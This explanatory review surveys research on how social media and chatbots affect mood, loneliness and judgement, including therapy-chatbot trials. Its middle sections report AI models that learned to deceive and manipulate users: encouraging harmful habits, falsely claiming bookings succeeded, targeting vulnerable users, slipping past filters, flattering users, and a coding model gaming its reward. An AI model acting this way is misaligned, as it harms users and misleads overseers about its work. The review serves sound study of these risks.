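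The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) did not retract the paper. In *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, the journal's editor-in-chief, Verma, wrote that Facebook, as a private company, was under no obligation to follow the US rules on research with human subjects, and that the editors had thought it appropriate to publish the paper. He added that it was "nevertheless a matter of concern" that Facebook's practices might not have been fully consistent with the principles of obtaining informed consent and letting participants opt out.

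The psychologist Tal Yarkoni defended the study, arguing that Facebook had only removed posts, not invented any; that the feed was already heavily manipulated; that research was a better motive than most for altering it; and that people influence one another all the time. Surrence (2014), in *The Problem With the Facebook Emotional Contagion Study*, calls these reasons unsatisfying as a general defence. *Staking out the unclear ethical terrain of online social experiments* reports that a group of ethicists also thought the press had exaggerated the danger, and feared that the attacks would discourage research. Yarkoni is right about the feed, but that is not very reassuring. Facebook's algorithm was choosing posts for relevance and engagement before the experiment and continued to do so afterwards, without a control group to measure the effect on people's moods.

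### Paying people to stay away

A more direct approach is to take people off a platform and ask how they feel. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) had people deactivate Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. Participants reported higher wellbeing and spent more time watching television alone and seeing friends and family. After the experiment, they used Facebook less and valued access to it less. How much they had used Facebook before was therefore a poor guide to how it affected them.

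The largest experiment of this kind took place before the 2020 US presidential election. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent at least 15 minutes a day on the platform. They offered about a quarter of participants $150 to stay off it for six weeks, and everyone else $25 to stay off for the first week only. Both groups had agreed to deactivate and knew what the study involved, so the six-week group was less likely to tell the researchers what they seemed to want to hear. Afterwards, participants reported how much of the past four weeks they had felt happy, depressed or anxious.

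Deactivating Facebook improved a combined score for the three feelings by 0.060 standard deviations, and deactivating Instagram by 0.041. The Instagram result did not meet the researchers' threshold for statistical significance after they adjusted for testing 61 outcomes. The average effect across both platforms was equivalent to about 3.8% of people saying they were happy "often" instead of "sometimes". Psychological interventions such as cognitive behavioural therapy average about 0.27 standard deviations, so the effect of deactivating Facebook was a little over a fifth as large.

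The average may hide larger effects in some groups. Instagram deactivation improved the score of women aged 18 to 24 by 0.111, while Facebook deactivation helped people over 35 most. The researchers had not planned these comparisons, so the figures need confirming.

Tracking software on some participants' phones showed that about three-quarters of the time freed from Facebook, and all the time freed from Instagram, went to other apps. The benefit therefore did not come from using screens less in general, but probably from what differs between apps such as Instagram and YouTube. Earlier experiments had found an average improvement of 0.11, and the largest, 0.47, came from a study of only 140 people. Small studies can easily produce large numbers by chance, so the 2020 figures are the safer guide.

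These results have limits. Fewer than one in a hundred of those invited took part, and all of them were willing to leave the platform for $25 a week. Meta, which owns both platforms, collaborated on the research, though the academics were unpaid and had the final say over the analysis and the text. The main limit is that the experiment compared using a platform with not using it. It shows that these products affect how people say they feel, but not how much a company could improve its users' mood if it tried.

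### Five minutes with GPT-4

Unlike a feed, which passes on what friends have written, a chatbot writes its own reply to each person. In *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence*, Heffner, Qin and colleagues (2025) measured how such replies affect mood within minutes. They had 334 people hold three conversations of about five minutes each with GPT-4, an OpenAI model, on topics drawn at random from a list that included gratitude, guilt, depression and hurt feelings. Another 193 people wrote about the same topics for one minute per topic and received no reply. After each topic, everyone rated their current happiness from 0 to 100.

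People were happier after talking to the chatbot than after writing on nine of the twelve topics the groups had in common. The chatbot's advantage grew by about 1.4 points with each step from the most pleasant topic, gratitude, to the least pleasant, hurt feelings. Judging by the reported test statistic, the overall difference was about half a standard deviation. That is far larger than the deactivation effects, but a rating given seconds after a conversation is much easier to change than a summary of the past four weeks.

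To see how this happened, the researchers had another copy of GPT-4 score the tone of every message. In 90% of cases, the chatbot followed the user's tone but stayed more positive. On unpleasant topics, users' messages then became more positive as the conversation went on. The chatbot had more influence on these topics, where its previous message accounted for 68.6% of the explained variation in the tone of the user's next one, compared with 46.1% on pleasant topics.

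A simple formula predicted how happy people would be after a conversation. It scored each message by how much more positive it was than expected. The expected tone was neutral for the opening message and matched the opening message's tone for later ones. Higher scores went with greater happiness, especially at the start and end of a conversation. By this formula, someone who begins by describing a betrayal and ends mildly hopeful gets a bigger boost in happiness than someone who was mildly hopeful all along.

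The study is useful here because nothing about the betrayal has changed in those five minutes. In the terms used for Maya's rating, M has risen while C has stayed the same. The study's design is weaker than that of the Facebook experiments, though. The researchers assigned topics at random, but their main text does not describe randomly assigning people to talk or to write, and the two groups differed. The chatbot users averaged 44.8 years old and were mostly men, while the writers averaged 37.2 and were mostly women. The result held when Heffner and colleagues controlled for age, gender, education and depression. They also found that the chatbot users' opening messages, written before any reply, matched the writers' entries in length and tone.

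It is harder to tell whether the chatbot cheered people up or writing brought them down. People who spend a minute describing hurt feelings and are then immediately asked how happy they are could well report being less happy, and the chatbot users had several more minutes to recover. Heffner and colleagues caution that a chatbot that steers people towards the positive may distract them from dealing with the problem. They suggest that this steering could come from training on human feedback.

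### Less lonely until the next morning

Chatbots can have a similar effect on loneliness. In *When lonely hearts turn to AI*, a Harvard Gazette podcast discussion, Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School describes his group's experiments. People felt less lonely after talking to a chatbot designed to be caring and friendly, and the loneliest benefited most. The relief was gone by the next day, but it returned each time they talked to the chatbot over the course of a week.

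A survey at the end of each conversation would therefore show an improvement seven days running, and a survey at breakfast would show none.

De Freitas thinks the finding is worth celebrating because other technologies have not been shown to relieve loneliness. He adds that his group tested only what the technology can do, and that a company selling it may have other incentives. But Greg Epstein, the humanist chaplain at Harvard and MIT, thinks the same result suggests an addictive technology, because the relief is gone by morning and people come back for more. That inference is too quick, since the effects of a meal or a painkiller also wear off, and people don't think less of them for that. His worry would be more justified if the comfort took away people's reason to call a friend. Only a study that follows people for weeks could show whether it does.

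### When a company changes the chatbot

People who rely on a chatbot for comfort are also exposed to its maker's decisions. According to Harvard Gazette's *Chatbot attachment issues*, De Freitas and colleagues analysed 54,861 Reddit posts to study two such decisions. In February 2023 the companion app Replika abruptly removed erotic roleplay, after Italy's data protection authority raised concerns about minors. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced the model behind ChatGPT with GPT-5, which was reportedly colder and less *sycophantic*, meaning less inclined to flatter users and agree with them without good reason.

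The researchers compared posts from the 30 days before and the 30 days after each update. The share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% on the Replika forum and from 20% to 33% on the ChatGPT forum. Users wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else". Among posts that expressed this loss, about 20% on the Replika forum and 15% on the ChatGPT forum also mentioned mental health, in words such as "depressed" or "can't cope".

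These changes are over a hundred times the size of those in the Facebook experiment, but they come from a very different population. People who post on a forum about a chatbot are probably among its heaviest users, and an unpopular update gives unhappy ones a reason to post, so the share of negative posts can jump without most users feeling any different. There was also no control group. De Freitas acknowledges that his team, like the Facebook researchers, measured what people wrote rather than how they felt. Still, the posts describe feelings at some length, so they are better evidence of distress than a count of emotional words in status updates.

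De Freitas recommends that companies avoid updates that change a chatbot's warmth or personality. This would spare attached users a good deal of grief, but it would also preserve flattery that users had grown used to. A developer who treated the mood of those forums as a sign of wellbeing would have concluded that making ChatGPT less sycophantic was a step backwards.

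## Do models trained on users' approval learn to manage users' judgement?

A chatbot's ability to lift people's moods affects its training only if the training leads it to use that ability. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that Meta had already trained to avoid harmful replies, and trained it further to win users' approval. Other language models, rather than real people, played the users and rated the replies.

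### Learning from thumbs-up

Companies have reasons to train on their users' reactions. Thumbs-up clicks are free to collect, show what customers like and help fit a model to individual tastes. Williams and colleagues advise against the practice but expect it to continue because of the money involved.

In each round of training, simulated users scored the current model's replies from 1 to 10. The researchers marked the best-scoring sixteenth of the conversations thumbs-up and the worst-scoring sixteenth thumbs-down, then trained the model to reply more like it had in the approved ones. They gave it no examples of manipulative replies, so it could arrive at one only through random variation in its own answers.

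| Setting | The simulated user | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | Describes a habit such as gambling or drinking and wants encouragement to carry on | Encourage the habit |
| Booking help | Wants a flight, hotel, table or ticket, and can't see that the booking tool has returned an error | Claim that the booking succeeded, or cast doubt on the trip |
| Advice on a risky choice | Is unsure whether to try something such as smoking | Leave out the drawbacks, so that more users go ahead |
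| Political questions | Gives away a political opinion in the question | Agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

Before training, the model did little of this, though it already tended to agree with people about politics and sometimes gave poor advice about risky choices. The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and grew more extreme. In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist who spends much of her pay on lottery tickets writes that she is thinking of selling medicine from work to buy more tickets. The trained model calls the plan clever and tells her she would only be borrowing.

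Williams and colleagues call this behaviour *feedback gaming* rather than Everitt and Hutter's *feedback tampering*, because they think the latter fits deeper and more lasting changes, for example to a person's values. The distinction matters for Maya. The simulated pharmacist wanted permission before the conversation began, and the model learned to give it rather than to make her want it. Simulated users also don't exist after the conversation, so they can't go on expecting less. The setting with risky choices comes closest to changing a person, because the model persuades an undecided user to act and then gets a better rating when the user has a good experience. So the experiment shows that training readily produces behaviour that pleases users at once, but it doesn't test whether training would also produce the slower strategy of lowering their standards.

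### Two users in a hundred

In those runs every simulated user rewarded bad advice, which is unrealistic because many people who seek therapy want to hear hard truths. The researchers therefore split the therapy users into "gameable" users, who approved when the model encouraged their bad habits, and others, who approved of sound advice. Each conversation opened with notes on the user, like those an assistant might keep in its memory, which described gameable users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage their habits while giving everyone else sound advice.

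A calculation with invented numbers shows why it doesn't help much that such users are rare. Suppose encouragement earns 2 points more than sound advice with a gameable user, and 3 points less with anyone else. If q is the probability that the present user is gameable, encouragement pays when

2q > 3(1 − q), which means q > 0.6.

If the model knows nothing about the user, q is 0.02, and sound advice earns more with everyone. Now suppose that 90% of gameable users say the chatbot is the only one who understands them, and that 1% of other users say so. Among the people who say it, the share who are gameable is

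(0.02 × 0.9) / (0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.01) ≈ 0.65,

and encouraging them earns more. What counts is how easily the model can recognise gameable users, and training rewards it for getting better at that.

A model can learn to target gameable users from almost any cue. In a further run, half the users were gameable, and the notes differed only in saying that gameable users liked red and the others liked blue. The model learned the harmful behaviour faster than it had from notes about gullibility, possibly because the word "gullible" makes a safety-trained model more careful. In another run, both groups opened with identical messages, so the model had to infer the type of user from the rest of the conversation. It gave harmful replies in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of conversations with the others, so a model that can't reliably tell the two groups apart can also harm people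 who never rewarded bad advice.

An assistant that remembers past chats has much better cues about a user than a favourite colour. For example, it can remember that Maya writes late, mostly after bad days, and thanks it when it consoles her. Paid raters are safer in this respect, Williams and colleagues note, because a model usually knows nothing about the particular rater who will judge its reply.

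Targeting also makes the harm harder to find. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language often showed no change, even in models trained only on gameable users. The model trained with 2% gameable users scored the same as the untrained model.

### Safety training and a filter

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. They first mixed ordinary safety data into every round of training, where it made up as much as 75% of the material. In the therapy setting the model kept encouraging harmful habits, but its scores on the standard tests improved, so a developer who relied on those tests would have thought the problem was shrinking.

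They then had another model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, though no version of the filter worked well everywhere. In the booking setting, it stopped the model from lying about failed bookings, but the model learned to discourage users from booking instead, with questions such as "are you sure you want to go to New York with this weather?" The researchers had told the filter that users couldn't see the errors and that hiding them counted as deception, but it still let these conversations through. In the therapy and political settings, the filter caught the blatant cases, but the model learned to give harmful replies from the borderline ones that remained. A filter on Maya's assistant would presumably remove a reply advising her to give up looking for work, but probably not one advising her to be kind to herself this week, even if it was the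 thirtieth such reply.

The researchers also asked trained models to write out their reasoning before answering. The reasoning nearly always presented the harmful reply as good for the user. One simulated user was a restaurant owner three days off methamphetamine who was tempted to take some to get through the week. When the notes described him as overly dependent on the chatbot, the model wrote that its goal was to help him feel better and keep his job, and urged him to take the drug. When the notes described him as open to other ways of managing stress, it encouraged him to stay clean. Williams and colleagues caution that such reasoning may not reflect what actually produces a reply, and their instructions pressed the model hard for its motives. Still, the reasoning mentioned the user's wellbeing in both cases, so reading an assistant's stated reasons may be an unreliable way to check it.

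The same pattern appeared in three versions of another model family, Gemma-2, the largest with 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). All of these models are small and old by current standards, and there seems to be no direct replication on newer ones. The researchers concede that their simulations favoured this result in some respects, because the booking tool always failed and risky choices always turned out pleasantly. They reply that even if only a few real users behave like the gameable simulated ones, training can still single them out. That is plausible, but it assumes that those users give enough feedback for training to pick up the pattern. Training on conversations of up to ten steps was unstable and produced no clear increase in harm, so the experiments don't show what training on longer conversations would do.

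### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A few months later a related problem appeared in ChatGPT, which OpenAI said 500 million people used each week. On 24 and 25 April 2025 the company released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new version flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

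OpenAI trains its models on several rewards, including scores for correctness, safety and whether users like the reply. The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. This and other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. It adds that clicks can favour agreeable replies and that the model's memory of past chats sometimes made the flattery worse.

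Before the company released the update, automated tests looked good and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no release test for sycophancy and launched the update based on the users' reactions. The user trial measured thumbs-up clicks, preferences between versions and patterns of use, so unlike the expert testers, it relied on much the same approval that had helped to distort the model.

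This is OpenAI's account of its own mistake, and the company calls its explanation an early assessment. The flattery came with the update, but OpenAI's two posts don't separate the effect of the clicks from that of the other changes. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. That would count against flattery that people come to regret but, like the later follow-up in Maya's case, it would miss cases where users' standards had been lowered.

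### Advice that takes the user's side

The GPT-4o episode left open how flattery affects the people who receive it. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) first measured how often 11 widely used models approve of what a user has done. On 3,027 general requests for advice, people approved in 39% of cases, and the paper gives the models' rate as 48% higher, apparently in percentage points. The models also approved in 51% of 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute, all chosen because the forum had decided that they had. They approved of 47% of 6,560 statements describing harmful or dishonest acts. The paper's headline figure, that models affirm users 49% more often than humans do, appears to be the average of 48%, 51% and 47%.

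The Decoder describes one case in which someone asked whether it was all right to have hung their rubbish on a tree in a park that had no bins. The most popular human answer was that visitors to a park without bins are expected to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o praised the person's intention to clean up and called the lack of bins unfortunate.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, 1,605 participants imagined being the person at fault in one of four disputes from the forum, and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of their conduct. In the third, 800 participants spent eight turns discussing a real conflict from their own lives with a model set up to do one or the other. Everyone then rated how right they felt they had been, and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise put things right.

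After the live chat, people who had talked to the approving model felt 25% more in the right (about one point on a seven-point scale) and were 10% less willing to make amends (about half a point). The effects were larger in the imagined disputes, where people felt 43% to 62% more in the right and were 21% to 28% less willing to make amends. In messages to the other person in the dispute, 75% of participants who had received disapproval apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received approval.

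The same people rated the approving replies 9% to 15% higher in quality. They trusted the model more and were 13% more willing to return to it with similar questions, and many described it as objective or fair. Thumbs-up ratings on these conversations would therefore have favored the replies that made people less willing to settle their disputes. A warmer or cooler tone made no difference to how people judged themselves. Telling people that a reply came from an AI lowered their opinion of it but didn't reduce its influence on them, so labeling replies as AI-written is unlikely to help much.

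It is less certain that the approving advice was always worse. In the imagined disputes the forum had judged who was at fault, but in the live chats nobody knew, and the disapproving model disapproved of everyone. Some participants had presumably behaved well and were blamed unfairly, so part of the difference may come from excessive criticism rather than flattery. The researchers had no neutral condition, because people tended to read neutral replies as approval. They also measured what people intended after one conversation, not whether anyone later apologised.

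Still, these experiments come closer than the mood studies to showing a change in people's judgement. Participants came away with a better opinion of their own conduct, although the conflict itself had not changed.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) found similar evidence in ordinary use. For *Who's in Charge?*, they analysed 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai, the chatbot site of Anthropic, where the two lead researchers work. They looked for conversations that could lead users to form false beliefs, adopt value judgements that aren't really their own, or act against their values. Severe cases made up fewer than one in a thousand conversations, but they were more common when people discussed relationships and lifestyle. In some, the assistant called a partner "toxic" or "narcissistic" without asking what the user valued. In others, it wrote complete romantic messages for users, and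 a few people who sent them later regretted using words that weren't their own.

Among conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received thumbs-up more often than average. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, a program that predicts which reply people would prefer and supplies the reward in training. Although it was trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, it sometimes scored the disempowering one higher. These are correlations, and few users rate anything, so the ones who do may be unusual. Some people may also like having decisions made for them. But the simulated model learned to exploit this kind of pattern, which is rare overall and well rewarded where it occurs.

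### Training on live conversations

Researchers are now publishing ways to train models directly on what users write. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses a public collection of more than a million conversations with ChatGPT. In about 27% of the users' messages, the user tried a request again and included feedback, such as a correction or a demand for more detail. For these messages, a model rewrote the earlier answer to address the feedback, and training favoured the rewritten version. For other requests, a reward model ranked 64 candidate replies using a *persona*, a summary of what that user seemed to like in earlier chats. Jin and colleagues report gains in personalisation and in following instructions. They trained on stored conversations, not on an assistant in use.

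Corrections carry more information than clicks, and only 1.25% of the messages were praise, so this method is less exposed to flattery than a thumbs-up reward. The persona is the riskier part because it gives the training process a description of what each person rewards, as the notes on gameable users did in the simulation. If Maya's persona recorded that she likes reassurance, reassuring replies would score higher.

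Cursor, which makes software for programmers, already does something similar with a product in daily use. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company turns users' reactions to its coding model into rewards and can release a retrained version every five hours. Users of the retrained model kept slightly more of its edits and sent fewer dissatisfied replies. The model also learned to game the reward in two ways. Cursor had been discarding any example in which the model issued a broken command, so the model began to issue broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid the penalty. Later it learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written.

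Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are less likely to work on real users, because people trying to get work done notice when it doesn't get done. That holds for code, since users can see whether it runs. But the participants who left a chat more convinced of their own innocence had no similar way to tell that something was wrong, and they called the model fair.

A reward doesn't have to come from the user. *TherapyGym* (2026) describes a therapy chatbot that learns from scores for clinical skill and safety, which language models assign after it talks to simulated patients. This removes the incentive to please the patient, but the chatbot could still learn to say whatever the models score highly, and a good score for technique doesn't show that a patient is better.

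None of the systems described here learned from users' ratings of their own lives. They learned from approval, corrections, retained edits or marks for technique, most of which arrived within minutes or hours. Immediate approval is a reasonable stand-in for a mood score at the end of a chat, but a poor one for the monthly life rating in Maya's case, which an assistant could raise by changing what she expects. To test whether an assistant would do this, a developer would have to train one on such ratings from real people and keep a separate record of their jobs and debts during training.

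## When people feel better after using a chatbot, do their lives go better?

Researchers who test chatbots as a treatment for depression or anxiety follow people for weeks and often find that users improve. Improvement can mean that people feel less miserable, that they cope better with work and family, or that their circumstances have changed, but most trials have measured only how people said they felt.

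### Symptoms, functioning and records

The Patient Health Questionnaire, or PHQ-9, is a standard *symptom questionnaire* for depression. It lists nine problems, such as feeling down, sleeping badly and feeling like a failure, and asks how often each has bothered the person over the past two weeks. Each answer is scored from 0 (not at all) to 3 (nearly every day), for a maximum total of 27. Clinicians often assess people further for depression if they score 10 or above. The GAD-7 is a similar questionnaire covering seven symptoms of anxiety.

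The Work and Social Adjustment Scale (WSAS) covers functioning instead. People rate from 0 to 8 how much their problem interferes with work, running a home, social life, hobbies they pursue alone and close relationships. England's public talking-therapy service has patients fill it in alongside the other two forms, so collecting it is practical. But the ratings are still patients' own judgments, and someone who has stopped minding a problem may choose a 3 instead of a 5 even if it interferes as much as before.

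Other people and organisations also hold information about how someone is functioning, such as an employer's attendance records or a university's exam results. Consoling someone can change these only by changing what they do.

Suppose Maya scores 12 on the PHQ-9, with 3 points for feeling down, 2 each for loss of interest, bad sleep, tiredness and feeling like a failure, and 1 for poor concentration. After a month of consolation from a chatbot, she rates feeling down and loss of interest at 1 and feeling like a failure at 0, and the rest stay the same. Her total falls to 7, below the usual threshold. Her WSAS score may hardly change, because she went to work every day throughout, and she still works as much overtime as before.

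If Maya had been clinically depressed, this drop would be valuable in itself, because relieving misery is much of the purpose of treatment. A symptom questionnaire is therefore a reasonable way to judge a treatment, but a poor way to tell whether someone's job or debts have improved.

### Trials of therapy chatbots

In the best-known early trial, from 2017, Kathleen Kara Fitzpatrick and colleagues tested the chatbot Woebot on 70 young adults, mostly students. Woebot led people through exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy. Half the participants used it for two weeks, and the other half received an e-book about depression. Depression scores on the PHQ-9 fell in the Woebot group but not in the e-book group, a difference of about 0.44 standard deviations. Anxiety scores on the GAD-7 fell in both groups.

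Li and colleagues pooled 15 randomised trials of mental health chatbots in a 2023 meta-analysis. Compared with control groups, users' symptoms of depression fell by 0.64 standard deviations and their general distress by 0.70. Overall psychological wellbeing improved by 0.32, but the 95% interval ran from −0.13 to 0.78, so the data were also compatible with no improvement. The evidence was therefore stronger for relief from symptoms than for a broader improvement in how people felt about their lives.

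Therabot, a newer chatbot from Dartmouth College, writes its own replies using a generative language model. Michael Heinz and colleagues published a trial of it in the journal *NEJM AI* in 2025. According to Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025), they observed that existing companion chatbots can be very engaging but that nobody trains or evaluates them for treating clinical symptoms. The trial included 210 adults who had depression or anxiety or were at high risk of an eating disorder. National Elf Service's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms* reports that 106 people had access to Therabot for eight weeks, with daily prompts to use it during the first four, while 104 were on a waiting list.

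Therabot users' symptoms fell by an average of 51% for depression, 31% for anxiety and 19% for concerns related to eating disorders, according to Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026). These percentages compare users with their own starting point, and people on the waiting list also improved. In the depression group, PHQ-9 scores fell by 6.13 points after four weeks with Therabot and by 2.63 points on the waiting list. After eight weeks, the drops were 7.93 and 4.22. Roughly half the improvement in depression might therefore have happened without Therabot. The difference between the groups was still large, at 0.85 to 0.90 standard deviations for depression and 0.63 to 0.84 for the other two conditions.

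The improvement in symptoms also lasted through the second month, when no one was reminding participants to use the chatbot. The Center for Technology and Behavioral Health's *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment* lists the other outcomes as engagement, satisfaction and the strength of the bond between user and chatbot, which resembled the bond in ordinary outpatient therapy. The trial therefore shows that people with mental health disorders reported fewer symptoms, but not whether they worked, studied or socialised more. Staff also had to step in 15 times over safety concerns such as suicidal thoughts, so the result applies to a supervised chatbot.

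### Why it matters that people know they got the chatbot

A drug trial can use a dummy pill to keep participants from knowing which treatment they are getting, but participants in a trial that compares a chatbot with a waiting list know which group they are in. This can widen the gap between the groups' answers. Users who expect to recover may feel more hopeful and judge the same week more favorably. Some may report feeling better to please the researchers or out of gratitude to the chatbot. People on the waiting list may be disappointed, or may delay looking for other help because they expect treatment later.

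Even a small distortion could matter. After four weeks, the gap between the two depression groups in the Therabot trial was 3.5 points. If each user marked two of the nine problems one step lower than they otherwise would have, that would account for 2 of those points. There is no evidence that this happened, but a waiting-list trial with self-reported symptoms can't rule it out. The Center for Technology and Behavioral Health recommends that future studies compare Therabot with an active alternative and with in-person therapy of similar length.

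Kuta (2026) tested a chatbot for solution-focused therapy, a brief form of counselling that concentrates on what a person wants to achieve. Users scored somewhat better on depression and anxiety than the comparison group, but the differences could have been due to chance. The trial may have been too small or too short to show a clear effect.

### Advice compared with talk about hobbies

One way to keep expectations similar is to give everyone a chatbot. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), most of whom work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, did this in *People readily follow personal advice from AI* with 2,302 adults broadly representative of the UK. Participants chose a topic (health, career or relationships), answered questions about it, and then talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. A randomly selected control group talked to it about a hobby or interest instead. The rest each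 talked to one of eight versions of the adviser, which differed in whether the model was told to be especially careful, to give concrete steps or to use what it knew about the person.

Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had received personal advice said they had followed it, compared with 59.5% of the control group, where the model also tended to offer suggestions. People were about as likely to follow advice with serious consequences as trivial advice. Even among those who rated their problem as very severe, 62% said they had followed the model's advice.

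The researchers combined ten questionnaires into a single wellbeing score. These covered depression, anxiety, physical symptoms, sleep, social life, feelings about work, current mood and general wellbeing. The results were:

| Comparison | Right after the conversation | Two to three weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Personal advice against hobby talk | −0.09 (−0.15 to −0.03) | −0.02 (−0.07 to 0.04) |
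| Advice that used personal information against hobby talk | −0.07 (−0.13 to −0.01) | 0.00 (−0.06 to 0.06) |

The brackets give 95% intervals. If the score has a standard deviation of about 1, as such combined scores usually do, these differences are very small. Going by the second interval in the first row, any lasting advantage of advice over hobby talk was probably at most about 0.04. At the follow-up, advice that used personal information did better than advice that didn't by 0.05, but it only matched a chat about gardening or football. Between 6% and 8% of people in each group moved above the clinical threshold on a short test for depression or anxiety, so advice did not seem to harm people more often than hobby talk did.

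At the follow-up, people who followed the advice had improved by 0.11 more than people who didn't. People who followed suggestions about their hobbies also improved more than those who didn't, by 0.17. Luettgau and colleagues suggest that acting on advice may help people whatever the subject, that people who were ready to change may have been more likely both to follow advice and to improve, or that people who tend to report following advice may also tend to report feeling better.

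The drop right after the conversation is relative to hobby talk, which raised people's wellbeing for a while. Talking about a problem also raised it, but less. A developer who rewarded an assistant for wellbeing scores collected at the end of each conversation would therefore favour one that asked Maya about her weekend over one that asked about her job.

The trial has no group that skipped the conversation, so it can't show whether either kind of talk is better than none. Three weeks is also a short time to benefit from career advice. Someone who updated their CV in the first week would probably still be waiting for replies.

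### A month with a friendlier model

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) studied how repeated chatbot use affects people. The researchers, from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, altered Llama-3.1-70B, a mid-sized open model, to make it seek a relationship with the user more or less strongly. They did this with a *steering vector*, a pattern added to the model's internal activity at a chosen strength. At one extreme the model joked, claimed to have feelings and experiences, and showed interest in the user's friendship, while at the other it was cold and formal.

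In the main trial, 2,028 UK adults talked to one of five versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomly assigned people to discuss either personal and emotional topics or UK policy, and to talk to a model with or without memory of earlier chats. In another trial, 1,506 people had one conversation and answered the final questions a month later.

After the first conversation, people rated the warm, relationship-seeking models 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a scale from 0 to 100. By the twentieth conversation, the lead had shrunk to 4 points, because people tired of the warm models and grew to like the cold ones. People found both kinds equally helpful throughout. Since developers usually train models on preferences about single conversations, they are likely to overestimate how much people will like a warm model after a month.

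Attachment grew, however. Each week, participants rated how sad they felt when the conversations ended. Their ratings rose by about 2 points a week, and faster among people with relationship-seeking models, who averaged 6 points higher over the month. People in this group also said more often that they planned to seek AI companionship in future. Yet participants felt less understood by the model over time, and this decline was also faster with relationship-seeking models. These users may have wanted the conversations more while enjoying them less.

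Kirk and colleagues also measured attachment through behaviour. At the end, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to the model, and 44% did. The odds were about twice as high after a month of conversations as after a single conversation, although the researchers had not randomly assigned people to the two trials. Averaged across versions, people were no more likely to say goodbye to relationship-seeking models than to cold ones, so the behaviour only partly supports the ratings. Judging by how their answers changed, 23% of participants came to miss the model more while liking it less. The researchers estimate that one extra person fits this pattern for every 23 who use a relationship-seeking model instead of a cold one.

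Before and after the month, participants completed four established questionnaires, on depression and anxiety, general wellbeing, loneliness, and contact with family and friends. The researchers combined these into scores for emotional and social health, measured in standard deviations:

| Comparison after four weeks | Emotional health | Social health |
|---|---|---|
| Relationship-seeking against cold models | 0.00 (−0.05 to 0.05) | 0.04 (−0.02 to 0.10) |
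| Emotional topics against UK policy | −0.06 (−0.11 to −0.01) | No clear difference |
| Memory against no memory | No clear difference | No clear difference |

People's mood after each conversation improved more with the relationship-seeking models, by 2.5 points out of 100, but this benefit shrank over the month and did not show up in the questionnaire results. In the trial with a single conversation, none of these conditions made a difference a month later.

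People who talked about their feelings ended the month slightly worse off than people who talked about policy. To see whether the emotional conversations had done harm, Kirk and colleagues compared both groups with people who had only one conversation. Emotional health was 0.09 higher in the policy group than in the one-conversation group, and about the same in the feelings group (a difference of 0.01). The researchers therefore suggest that emotional conversations took up time that could have gone to something better. This comparison is the weakest part of the study, because people were not randomly assigned to the trials and the interval printed for the 0.09 difference (0.08 to 0.25) is so lopsided that it may contain a misprint.

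In both UK trials, how people felt right after talking was a poor guide to how they said they were doing weeks later. This matters because the immediate effect on mood would be the easiest effect for an assistant to produce. The participants were mostly well, however, and neither model was designed for therapy, so the results don't contradict the Therabot findings. Still, reported benefits are larger when the comparison group gets nothing (0.63 to 0.90), smaller when it gets something to read (0.44), and close to zero when it gets a conversation with a chatbot. Differences in participants and chatbots between trials must explain some of this pattern, but it would also be expected if part of the benefit came from using something new and friendly.

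### Learning to prefer the chatbot's advice

An assistant that is pleasant to talk to may also change whom people turn to. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a team at Google DeepMind asked 992 people to discuss relationship problems with a language model for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. Some models had no information about the user, some had access to earlier conversations, and some had a profile of the user based on a long survey.

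Whichever version they used, people felt closer to the model each day and found it more competent and useful. By the end, they were more comfortable asking it for advice than asking a friend, an acquaintance or an expert. People in the groups with no personalisation or with memory also became less comfortable asking humans for advice. This did not happen in the group with a survey profile, perhaps because a model that uses a profile feels more like a machine than one that remembers yesterday's chat.

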